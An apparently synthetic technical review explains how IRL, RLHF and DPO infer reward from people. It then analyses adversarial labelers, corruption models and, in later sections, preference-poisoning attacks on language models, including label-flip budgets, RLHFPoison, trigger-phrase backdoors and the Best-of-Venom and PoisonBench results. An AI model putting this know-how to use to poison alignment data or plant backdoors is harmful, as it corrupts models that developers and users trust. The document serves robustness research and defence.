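# Inferring human reward when some demonstrators and labelers may be adversarial

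## How machines infer reward from people

Reward inference means estimating what people want from what they do or choose. The evidence comes from demonstrators, who carry out a task such as driving while the machine observes, and labelers, who say which of two outputs, such as written answers, they prefer. The machine uses this evidence to fit a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It then chooses actions that score well under that function. Standard methods assume that all demonstrators and labelers are trying, perhaps clumsily, to show what is good. Some may instead want the machine to learn the wrong thing, and how much damage they can do depends on how these methods infer reward from behaviour.

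Engineers infer rewards from people because hand-written rewards can lead to behavior nobody intended. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. For other tasks, such as scrambling an egg, there is no obvious formula for the reward.

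### Rewards, policies and decision processes

Research on inferring reward usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which someone acts step by step and each action affects what comes next. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

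*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are "heater on" and "heater off". The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy, such as "heat whenever the room is below 70°F", is a rule that assigns each state an action or a probability for each action.

The value Q(s, a) of an action a in a state s is the total discounted reward that follows from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. In a room at 60°F, neither action gives an immediate reward, but switching the heater on has the higher value because it brings the room closer to the rewarded temperatures.

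### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust describe Google Maps as the largest published real-world use of IRL that they know of. A team fitted a route-preference reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

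To get from behaviour to reward, a learner needs a model of how the reward produces the behaviour. People make mistakes, so a model of perfect choice would fail at the first wrong turn. The usual replacement, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls standard, is Boltzmann rationality. Under it the chance of an action rises exponentially with the action's value:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

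β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, a person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from a fairly weak premise, which is that the person's reward is on average within some margin of the best possible, and the modeller assumes nothing further. A wider margin means a lower β. The standard model keeps β at zero or above, so it cannot represent someone who picks the worse action on purpose.

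The learner then applies Bayes' rule. For each candidate reward function, it multiplies the probabilities of all the actions it observed, weights the product by the candidate's prior probability, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a driver takes a scenic detour, reward functions that count only speed become less probable. After a hundred such detours, they have almost no probability left, even if the driver took the detours to mislead the learner.

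Even unlimited honest data are consistent with more than one reward. For any function h of the state, adding γ times the expected h of the next state to the true reward and subtracting the h of the current state changes the reward but not the best policy. Rawat and Rust point out that two rewards that agree on all observed behaviour can recommend different behaviour once the environment's transition rules change.

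"Adversarial IRL" usually refers to a training method in which two networks inside the learner compete, not to learning from hostile demonstrators. Fu, Luo and Levine developed the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's demonstrations from the machine's own attempts, and the reward estimate is taken from it. The other, the policy, learns to produce attempts that the discriminator cannot tell apart from the expert's. Fu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy, and "robust" in their title refers to rewards that keep working when the environment's dynamics change.

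### Comparisons, RLHF and DPO

Good demonstrations are expensive, and people can often judge an answer more cheaply than they can write one. Much of the evidence used to train language models therefore takes the form of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model links a comparison to reward. If options A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The Bradley-Terry formula is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β fixed at 1. Its prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The formula can also be inverted to estimate that difference from votes. If a share p of labelers prefers A, the fitted gap is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives one justification for the formula. Suppose that a labeler perceives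 each option's reward plus an independent random error and picks the option with the larger sum. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact probability of each choice.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a network that outputs one score for each prompt and answer, by minimising −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the votes, where σ is the logistic function in the formula above. Finally they train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started:

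maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy in training, π_ref is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Zeng and colleagues write out the solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ). This is Boltzmann choice again, now weighted by the starting model's probabilities. In InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose method later systems followed, the reward model's comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts and the final step used 31,000.

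RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. RLHF handles style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify, so false preference labels can't be corrected by running a test suite.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The solution above ties reward to policy, so one can solve it for the reward. For two answers to the same prompt, an awkward normalising constant cancels and leaves

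r(x, A) − r(x, B) = τ ln[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − τ ln[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)].

Substituting this expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives an objective that contains only the policy, so developers can train the policy directly on the votes. DPO and RLHF are not equivalent in general. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example with three possible answers in which DPO can put probability on an answer that no labeler saw, while RLHF cannot. Both methods treat each vote as an honest report of the labeler's preference.

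Demonstrations and comparisons are both choices of one behaviour, from all possible behaviours in a demonstration and from two in a comparison. Zeng and colleagues show that reward modelling in RLHF is the same calculation as IRL when there are only two actions and the reference policy is uniform. False demonstrations and false votes therefore enter the inference through the same formula, although a demonstration usually carries more information and can mislead more.

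### Assistance games

An assistance game treats the person as a player, whereas the methods so far treat the person only as a source of data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a machine act in the same environment. The human knows the reward parameters θ, while the machine starts with only a probability distribution over θ and has to learn from what the human does. At every step both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state, both actions and θ.

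The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the same paper, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that staples are better and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, which yields 0.02 less at first, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.45 to 0.55, and the robot expects this. Ordinary IRL would misread such a human because it assumes that the demonstrator maximises immediate reward.

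For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled one up to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals, and its assistant reduced the number of actions real players needed to finish a house. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated play. Over many rounds, the average reward of the human and assistant approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. In this model, the human's preferences may change from round to round, but the two players always share the same interests.

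Everything above depends on that last condition. Suppose the demonstrator is a saboteur and the owner wants only paperclips. The saboteur makes two staples, and a robot that trusts the demonstration makes 90 more instead of 90 paperclips. The robot infers a lot from a small action, which is useful when the demonstrator is trying to teach it but lets a saboteur do a lot of damage with little effort.

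### One reward behind every datum

Jeon and colleagues state the assumption that all these methods share: "Each feedback is an observation about the reward". They apply it widely. For instance, when someone hits a robot's off switch, the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. That inference is sound if the person wanted to prevent an accident, but backwards if they wanted to stop the robot from doing its job. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) adds that standard IRL assumes one observation model for all demonstrations and treats them as equally informative. The learner usually treats each datum as noisy evidence of a single reward and adds up the evidence.

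Even honest labelers can have combined preferences that no single set of rewards fits. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three labelers rank three answers, from best to worst, as 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. Each ranking is consistent, but when they are pooled, two thirds of the labelers prefer answer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1, which forms a cycle.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate about learners that assume people are Boltzmann rational. Given enough data, such a learner is guaranteed to find the right optimal policies only if people actually take the optimal action more often than any other. People who make random errors usually still meet that condition, but enough deliberate errors will violate it.

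If honest labelers prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, about 1.10 in A's favour. If 20% of the votes instead come from people who always vote for B, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% and the gap falls to ln 1.5, about 0.41. When one third of the votes are hostile, A's share is exactly half and the gap is zero. Above one third, the fitted reward favours B. The last column of the table gives the chance that a trained model answers A, if the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and the drift penalty is weak (τ = 0.1). With only these two answers possible, RLHF and DPO give the same figure.

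| Hostile share of votes | Votes for A | Fitted gap | Trained model answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.10 | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 30% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 | under 1% |

The trained model's behaviour barely changes at first, then changes sharply. When 20% of the votes are hostile, the fitted gap has shrunk by almost two thirds, but the model still answers A nearly every time, so someone who tested only the finished model would see little wrong. At 30% it answers A less consistently, and by 40% it mostly answers B.

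Careless labelers distort the result much less than hostile ones. If 20% of the votes were coin flips instead of hostile, A would keep 70% of the votes and the gap would be 0.85. Coin flips would have to make up 90% of the votes to shrink the gap as much as 30% hostile votes do, and no share of them could make it negative. The one-third threshold for hostile votes is specific to an honest majority of 75%, and it rises with the size of that majority. Collecting more votes does not help if the hostile share stays the same. With 20% hostile votes, a million votes would only estimate the distorted gap of 0.41 more precisely.

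## Kinds of untrusted source and models of corruption

The hostile voters in the last example all chose answer B every time. Real untrusted sources differ in what they know, what they want and how often they mislead, so a defence that stops one may do nothing against another. Researchers describe these sources either by how a person's answers depend on the truth or by how much of the data an attacker can change.

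### From careless to Byzantine

In one labeling task, a labeler compares pairs of answers, and the better answer in each pair appears on the left or the right at random. A careless labeler tries to pick the better answer but sometimes fails. The one-coin model is the simplest description of this behavior. It assumes the labeler is right with the same probability on every pair, such as 80% for a tired labeler.

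A spammer's labels carry no information about which answer is better, so they leave the learner's beliefs unchanged. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, give an exact test. Let a be the probability that the labeler says "left" when the left answer is better, and b the probability that they say "right" when the right answer is better. The labeler is a spammer if a + b = 1. This includes someone who flips a coin (a = b = 0.5) and someone who always clicks "left" (a = 1, b = 0), but the two are not equally easy to catch. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested spam filters on two datasets with known spammers. Most of the spammers were statistically indistinguishable from other labelers. The few who stood out tended to repeat one answer, so a filter that looks for randomness would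 miss those few.

A reversed source reports the opposite of the truth, which puts a + b below 1. Someone who is right 10% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 90% of the time, if the learner knows to flip their answers. Raykar and Yu point out that some standard methods for estimating labelers' error rates flip such answers automatically.

"Opposite" has two meanings in this literature. In *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016), hostile voters swap the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so they choose A 25% of the time where honest voters choose it 75% of the time. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) also considers voters who always choose the worse option. In the earlier example, voters who always choose the worse option erased the reward gap once they cast a third of the votes, while voters who swap the probabilities would need to cast half.

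A strategic labeler misreports only when this moves the result towards their own preferences, so their report depends on what they expect others to say. Suppose three labelers score an answer from 0 to 100 and the developer takes the average. One of them thinks the answer deserves 60 and expects the other two to give it 40. Reporting 60 would make the average about 47, while reporting 100 would make it 60. If this labeler expected the others to give it 60, they would report honestly, whereas a reversed source would still misreport.

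A targeted attacker is honest except on one subject. For example, a labeler might judge 95 of 100 pairs correctly but, on the other 5, pick the worse answer because it flatters a certain company. Their accuracy is 95%, so a check that gives each person a single score will rank them above the tired labeler. The one-coin model cannot describe them because it allows only one error rate per person. Kleindessner and Awasthi, in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, therefore let almost half of the workers have error rates that vary from task to task.

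A Byzantine source may behave in any way. Datar and colleagues assume that Byzantine voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm, and that one adversary may control them all. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that collusion is particularly harmful because many methods assume that labelers err independently of one another. Such a method treats five coordinated false labels as five independent pieces of evidence.

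The other five kinds are special cases of the Byzantine source, so a guarantee against Byzantine sources covers them too. But a learner that relies only on such a guarantee loses what it could gain from knowing a source's type, such as the information in a reversed source's votes. People can also change type. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) mentions workers who label the first few tasks accurately and the rest at random, so test questions at the start of the job would not catch them.

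### Models of corruption

Statistical guarantees usually specify only what an attacker may change, not the attacker's motives. In the table, N is the number of data points and ε is the fraction that is corrupted.

| Model | How much changes | When the attacker chooses | What the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Each label, with probability ε | No attacker | Labels |
| Huber's mixture | Each datum, with probability ε | Before the data exist | The whole datum |
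| Strong contamination | Up to εN data | After seeing all the data | The whole datum |
| Flip budget | Up to C labels | After seeing each honest label | Labels |
| Untrusted batches | Everything from a share ε of people | After seeing the honest people's data | All that those people supply |

Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, originally meant a mixture. Each datum comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution Q of the attacker's choosing with probability ε:

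(1 − ε)P + εQ.

The attacker may know P and the learner's algorithm but not the sample. The number of bad data is therefore random, and *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that it equals εN only on average. With 10,000 data and ε = 5%, the average is 500 and the number usually falls between about 455 and 545. The bad data are also drawn independently, so the attacker cannot coordinate them. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines a somewhat stronger "oblivious" attacker, who also commits before seeing the sample but can choose the bad data jointly.

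*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines strong contamination, in which an attacker inspects all N honest samples, removes up to εN of them and replaces them with arbitrary data. Unlike Huber's attacker, which can only add bad data, this one can also delete the honest samples that would have helped the learner most.

Papers on learning from human feedback do not use these names consistently. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Huber contamination" for an attacker that inspects the dataset and rewrites up to εN comparisons, which is strong contamination. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) stays closer to Huber's original model. An independent coin toss decides whether each reward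 is corrupted, although the attacker may adapt Q to what has happened so far. The two papers' guarantees therefore cover different attackers, even though both use the name "Huber".

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that a learner can offset the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the honest data first by collecting more data. Suppose an algorithm needs n data points to withstand an attacker who commits in advance. To withstand the same kind of attacker who looks first, the learner can collect a larger sample and run the algorithm on n points drawn from it at random. The larger sample may have to be very large, since its size in their theorem grows with the fourth power of n. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 votes, that is on the order of a trillion. They also show that some tasks do require a polynomially larger sample,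 so the increase is not just an artifact of the proof.

The models also differ in whether the attacker can alter the behaviours that people compare. In ordinary RLHF the developer's own model writes both answers and the labeler only votes, so a label-only corruption model fits. The labeler reads the answers before voting, which matches the attacker in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026), who cannot change the inputs but can choose false response values based on them. A demonstrator supplies the behaviour itself, and someone who uploads a finished dataset can alter both answers and votes. Mandal and colleagues' procedure for finding suspicious comparisons works directly when only the votes are false, but when the behaviours may be false too, they first have to filter out comparisons with abnormal features.

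A flip budget limits the number of false labels instead of their share. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that receives one comparison in each of K episodes. The attacker sees each honest label and may flip it, up to C times. The paper's bound on the learner's cumulative loss contains a term proportional to C. Averaged over episodes, that term shrinks towards zero if C stays at 500 as K grows, but not if C is always 5% of K.

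The limits above are on how much data is corrupted, whereas Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, limit how many people supply corrupted data. Their motivating case is a phone keyboard that learns from what millions of people type, some of whom may want to embarrass the company by teaching it bad corrections. Each person supplies a batch of data. A share ε of the batches may contain anything, including data chosen in response to the honest batches, and the rest are entirely honest.

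### One corruption share, three readings

Suppose 100 labelers each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, giving 10,000 votes, and honest votes favour the better answer 75 to 25 on every pair. A report that "5% of the data are corrupt" could then mean three things.

A 5% corruption rate could mean that 500 of 10,000 votes flipped at random. In each pair, the better answer's expected share of the votes then falls from 75% to 72.5%. If the flip rate is known, a learner can recover the original expected share exactly: (0.725 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.75. More votes make the corrected estimate more precise.

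Corruption of 5% could also mean that an attacker chose which 500 of the 10,000 votes to change. Changing 26 votes turns a 75–25 win into a 49–51 loss, so the attacker can reverse 19 of the 100 pairs. If the honest votes were split 55–45, six changes per pair would be enough, and the attacker could reverse 83. The correction formula for random flips fails because the attacker's flips are not random. Scoring each labeler also fails, since the attacker can spread the changes so that each labeler has about five. The learner can still check pairs against each other. Mandal and colleagues use trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits the reward to the 95% of comparisons it explains best and ignores the rest. If the untouched pairs show that people like clear answers, votes for muddled answers on the other pairs will fit badly. Honest dissenting votes will also fit badly, so trimming limits the damage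 without identifying exactly which votes were false. Trimming also requires the pairs' rewards to be related, because otherwise the learner could not use some pairs to check others.

Five percent corruption could also mean that five of the 100 labelers are hostile. They have the same 500 votes, but can cast at most five on any one pair. If the 95 honest labelers split 71–24, the attackers can only narrow the result to 71–29. They can tie or reverse a pair only if the honest labelers split 50–45 or closer.

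Keeping each person's votes together also makes attackers easier to catch. Suppose that all the pairs are of one kind and the developer is only estimating how often people choose the better answer. Over 100 votes, an honest person's rate will vary around 75% with a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. Five attackers in a group of 100 people would lower the overall rate by 3.75 points if they always chose the worse answer, but their records would be easy to spot. If they instead chose the better answer about 66% of the time, to stay within two standard deviations of the honest rate, they would lower the overall rate by less than half a point.

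Qiao and Valiant prove that this advantage is general. With m data points from each person, the smallest achievable error is of order ε/√m. Kamath, Majid and colleagues explain in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) that a learner that pools the data without tracking who supplied them cannot do better than ε. With 100 votes from each person, the two limits differ by a factor of ten, ignoring constants. Efficient algorithms come close to the ε/√m limit. In simulations with up to 49% hostile batches, the algorithm in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) did nearly as well as one that was told which batches were hostile.

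The improvement depends on honest labelers having similar true rates. Qiao and Valiant show that if those rates differ from the target by up to some amount, an error of that order is unavoidable. Differences of three or four points would eliminate most of the gain in this example, and honest labelers probably differ by more on subjective questions.

The learner also has to know who gave each label. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses two public preference datasets, MultiPref, which includes labeler identifiers, and HelpSteer2, which does not. In place of the missing identifiers, the paper uses each annotation's position in the record, which it acknowledges may add noise. An identifier also marks an account rather than a person, so five people with ten accounts each would appear as fifty labelers.

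### Hard cases

Suppose 20 of the 100 labelers sincerely prefer blunt answers to polite ones. They are not hostile, because they are reporting what they think, whereas a hostile source supplies evidence to make the result worse or to steer it towards some other aim. But most of the statistical models assume a single honest distribution and treat large departures from it as corruption. Jagabathula and colleagues, for instance, take the majority's opinion as the true label when a question is subjective, so a labeler who sincerely disagrees with it on most pairs counts as a reversed source. In practice, the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested often removed dissenters instead of spammers, and once they removed more than about 5% of labelers, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine labelers.

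Other people are sincere but have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labelers often make up an answer on the spot, guided by cues such as context. Someone who does this on every pair could count as a spammer under Raykar and Yu's test without meaning to cheat. Removing such people can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

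A labeler paid per task may let an AI answer. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), relaying reporting by 404 Media, describes contractors who lost their work on OpenAI projects for this reason. Reviewers were told to watch for repetitive wording and unusually fast work, but not to use AI detectors, which were described as unreliable in the guidelines. Such a labeler wants easy money and has no stake in what the model learns, so they are not hostile, and they are not a spammer either if the AI judges better than chance. But if 30 labelers consult the same AI, they repeat one judgment, including any mistakes, and a method that assumes independent errors counts it as 30 confirmations. Of the six kinds of source, only the Byzantine source allows for errors this closely linked, so the learner may need a defence against collusion even though these labelers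 are not coordinating.

Finally, a demonstrator may hide a few altered demonstrations among good ones. Suppose ten people each give 100 demonstrations of 200 steps, and one of them changes four steps in each of five demonstrations. The corruption share is then 10% of people, 0.5% of demonstrations, or 0.01% of steps. A method guaranteed to withstand 1% corruption covers this attacker if corruption is measured in demonstrations or steps, but not if it is measured in people. Rejecting all of this person's data would also discard 95 good demonstrations.

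*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) models this attacker with two numbers that the learner doesn't know, the share of demonstrations that are altered and the share of each altered demonstration that is changed. The method cuts every demonstration into parts, compares each part with a small set of trusted demonstrations and learns from the parts that pass. Distance from the trusted set is an unreliable test on its own, because a few wrong moves at key moments can ruin a demonstration that otherwise looks normal, and a new but correct way of doing the task can look very different. The method therefore combines two distance measures with a trained classifier, and keeps a rejected part if it earns nearly as much reward as the trusted version. That last check requires a reward that the learner can already measure, as in the LunarLander game used for the tests, but in reward inference the reward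 is unknown.

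## How few hostile labels change what is learned

In the earlier example, every vote was about the same pair of answers, and hostile voters had to cast a third of the votes to cancel out an honest majority of 75%. A real preference dataset covers thousands of subjects, and an attacker who cares about one of them only has to overcome the honest majority on that subject. Suppose a dataset of a million votes contains 20 honest votes about an obscure medicine, split 15 to 5. Ten hostile votes produce a tie, and an eleventh reverses the result. Those ten votes are a third of the votes about the medicine but 0.001% of the dataset.

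Most published figures give hostile labels as a share of the whole dataset, which partly explains why the figures vary so much. In some experiments, attacks on an undefended learner succeeded completely when 0.3% of the labels were hostile, while in others they succeeded only partly at 10%. Recent theory explains more of the variation.

### The effect of one flipped label

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as length and politeness, and training finds the weights that best fit the votes under the Bradley-Terry model. In this linear case, the votes affect the result only through one total per feature, which is the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's, summed over all comparisons. Two sets of votes on the same pairs that give the same totals therefore produce the same reward model.

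An attacker can therefore choose among many sets of votes to reverse. If the only feature is length, reversing one vote on a pair whose answers differ by 500 words has the same effect as reversing ten votes on pairs that differ by 50 words.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a matching result for DPO. They study log-linear policies, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest. Flipping one label changes that gradient by

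τ · [ψ(chosen) − ψ(rejected)],

where ψ lists an answer's features, "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the honest label, and τ is the drift parameter from the DPO formula. The model's current parameters do not appear in this expression. Anyone who holds the dataset can compute the influence of every label before training starts, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) builds a defence on the same fact.

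Training ends where the gradient is zero. Attackers who want it to end at parameters they choose must flip labels so that the resulting changes to the gradient cancel g, the gradient that the honest data would produce at those parameters. Yang and colleagues assume feature vectors of length at most 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2τ and the attack needs at least |g| / (2τ) flips. With τ = 0.1 and |g| = 20, it needs at least 100.

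A hundred flips would be enough only if all the shifts pointed the same way. Yang and colleagues also prove a sharper bound that uses the similarity μ between shifts, meaning the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two of them. If B is the length of the longest shift, no attack with K flips can hit the target exactly when

|g|² > B² · (K + μK(K − 1)).

In the same example, with B = 0.2, the minimum is 100 flips at μ = 1, 222 at μ = 0.2 and 10,000 at μ = 0. A dataset is therefore harder to steer when its comparisons differ in many unrelated ways than when they all depend on the same few features.

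These bounds can rule out an attack but cannot show that one exists. Deciding whether any set of flips reaches a given target is NP-hard in general, though a simple search may still succeed in practice. Yang and colleagues took 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes, and chose a target that they knew seven flips would reach. Two search methods found those seven flips, the faster one in about a seventh of a millisecond. After retraining, the policy was about 19 times closer to the attacker's target than to the policy trained on clean data. This was a small test, and the target was reachable by design. For policies that are not log-linear, such as a fully fine-tuned language model, the shift from flipping a label generally depends on the current parameters, so an attacker could only approximate it in advance.

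### The minimum number of flips

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, look for the attack that changes the votes least, by a labeler who cannot change the answers. Their reward model is linear in n fixed features, so the votes affect what it learns only through n totals. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different attacks have the same effect, and finding the one that changes the votes least is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

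Their lower bound starts from any attack that reaches the target. Let δ list how much that attack changes the probability of each label, and let Pδ be the part of δ that affects the n totals. The remainder of δ has no effect on the reward model, so an attacker can drop it or replace it. Counted in labels, every attack with the same effect costs at least

(sum of the squared entries of Pδ) / (largest entry of Pδ, ignoring sign).

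They also prove an upper bound on the number of hostile labels needed. On synthetic data, the lower bound and a close estimate of the number that suffices differed by a factor of three or four. The attacker began to save labels once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Adding features to the model never reduces the number of hostile labels needed to reach a given target, because the attacker then has to match more totals.

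Kusaka and colleagues tested this on language models, starting from an existing attack. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had flipped selected labels so that a model gave longer answers, which take more computation to produce, without losing its safety training. Kusaka and colleagues flipped 5% of labels in this way, then looked for an equivalent attack that needed fewer flips. They trained Phi-3.5-mini and two Llama-2 models (7 and 13 billion parameters) with DPO. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the new attack needed 20 to 30% fewer flips, or 3.5 to 4% of labels. On a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, it needed 8 to 13% fewer. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, it needed no fewer, because there were fewer training comparisons than the models had features.

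The version of the attack that flips fewer labels was often weaker. On the largest dataset, the original attack made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55% longer, and the version with fewer flips made them 27% longer. The theory assumes that the attacker can set the exact probability of each label and that the model's features stay fixed. In practice, each label is a vote for one answer, and DPO changes the entire model, including its features. For features that change during training, Kusaka and colleagues derive a much lower minimum number of flips, which they consider too pessimistic to describe real attacks.

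An experiment in which 5% of flips succeed therefore shows only that the minimum is 5% or less for that target.

### Adding comparisons to RLHF and DPO

Someone who contributes to a public dataset can add new comparisons instead of changing old ones. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, 2025) bound how many comparisons an attacker must add to make RLHF or DPO produce a chosen policy. They assume the attacker knows the existing data and the training method, and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

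Without any honest data, the number of comparisons an attacker needs against DPO grows roughly with the square of the distance between the target policy's parameters and the reference model's. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. This result depends on a penalty, with weight λ, that their version of DPO places on parameters far from the reference model's. The DPO objective described earlier has no such penalty, and at λ = 0 their lower bound on the number of comparisons disappears.

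The effect of honest data is less clear. Yang and colleagues cite this paper as showing that an attacker must add comparisons in proportion to the size of the original dataset. But the proportional terms are in the upper bounds, which give a number of comparisons that is enough for the attack but may not be necessary. The lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of existing comparisons, so on a large dataset it doesn't rule out an attack with very few added comparisons.

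Earlier experiments had made DPO look like the more fragile method. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters. Some of their attacks planted a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. They could poison DPO with 0.5% of the data, but reported that a backdoor needed at least 4% with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF commonly uses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found DPO fragile, but it used a noise process rather than an attacker to flip labels, and it compared DPO with more robust variants of DPO, not with RLHF.

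The theory from Nika and colleagues concerns moving a log-linear policy to a target for all prompts, whereas the backdoor experiments change a whole network's behaviour on prompts that honest users hardly ever write. Neither result shows that one method is safer in general.

### Experiments on language models, 2024

Three other studies from 2024 measured how far a small share of hostile comparisons could move a language model or its reward model.

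*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) flipped labels to promote one answer that the clean reward model ranked last. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons that favoured replies praising or criticising a named organisation or group, such as Coca-Cola or Planned Parenthood. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) altered comparisons so that a model would mention a brand or a political topic when a prompt ended with a trigger sentence, and ran versions of this test on 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

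| Study | Learner and data | Hostile data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B reward model, 30,000 safety comparisons | 0.3% of labels flipped | 100% success in promoting the worst answer |
| Wu and colleagues | Policy trained with RLHF, same data | 1% flipped; 5% flipped | Gives a randomly chosen target answer 93% and 99% of the time, up from under 1% |
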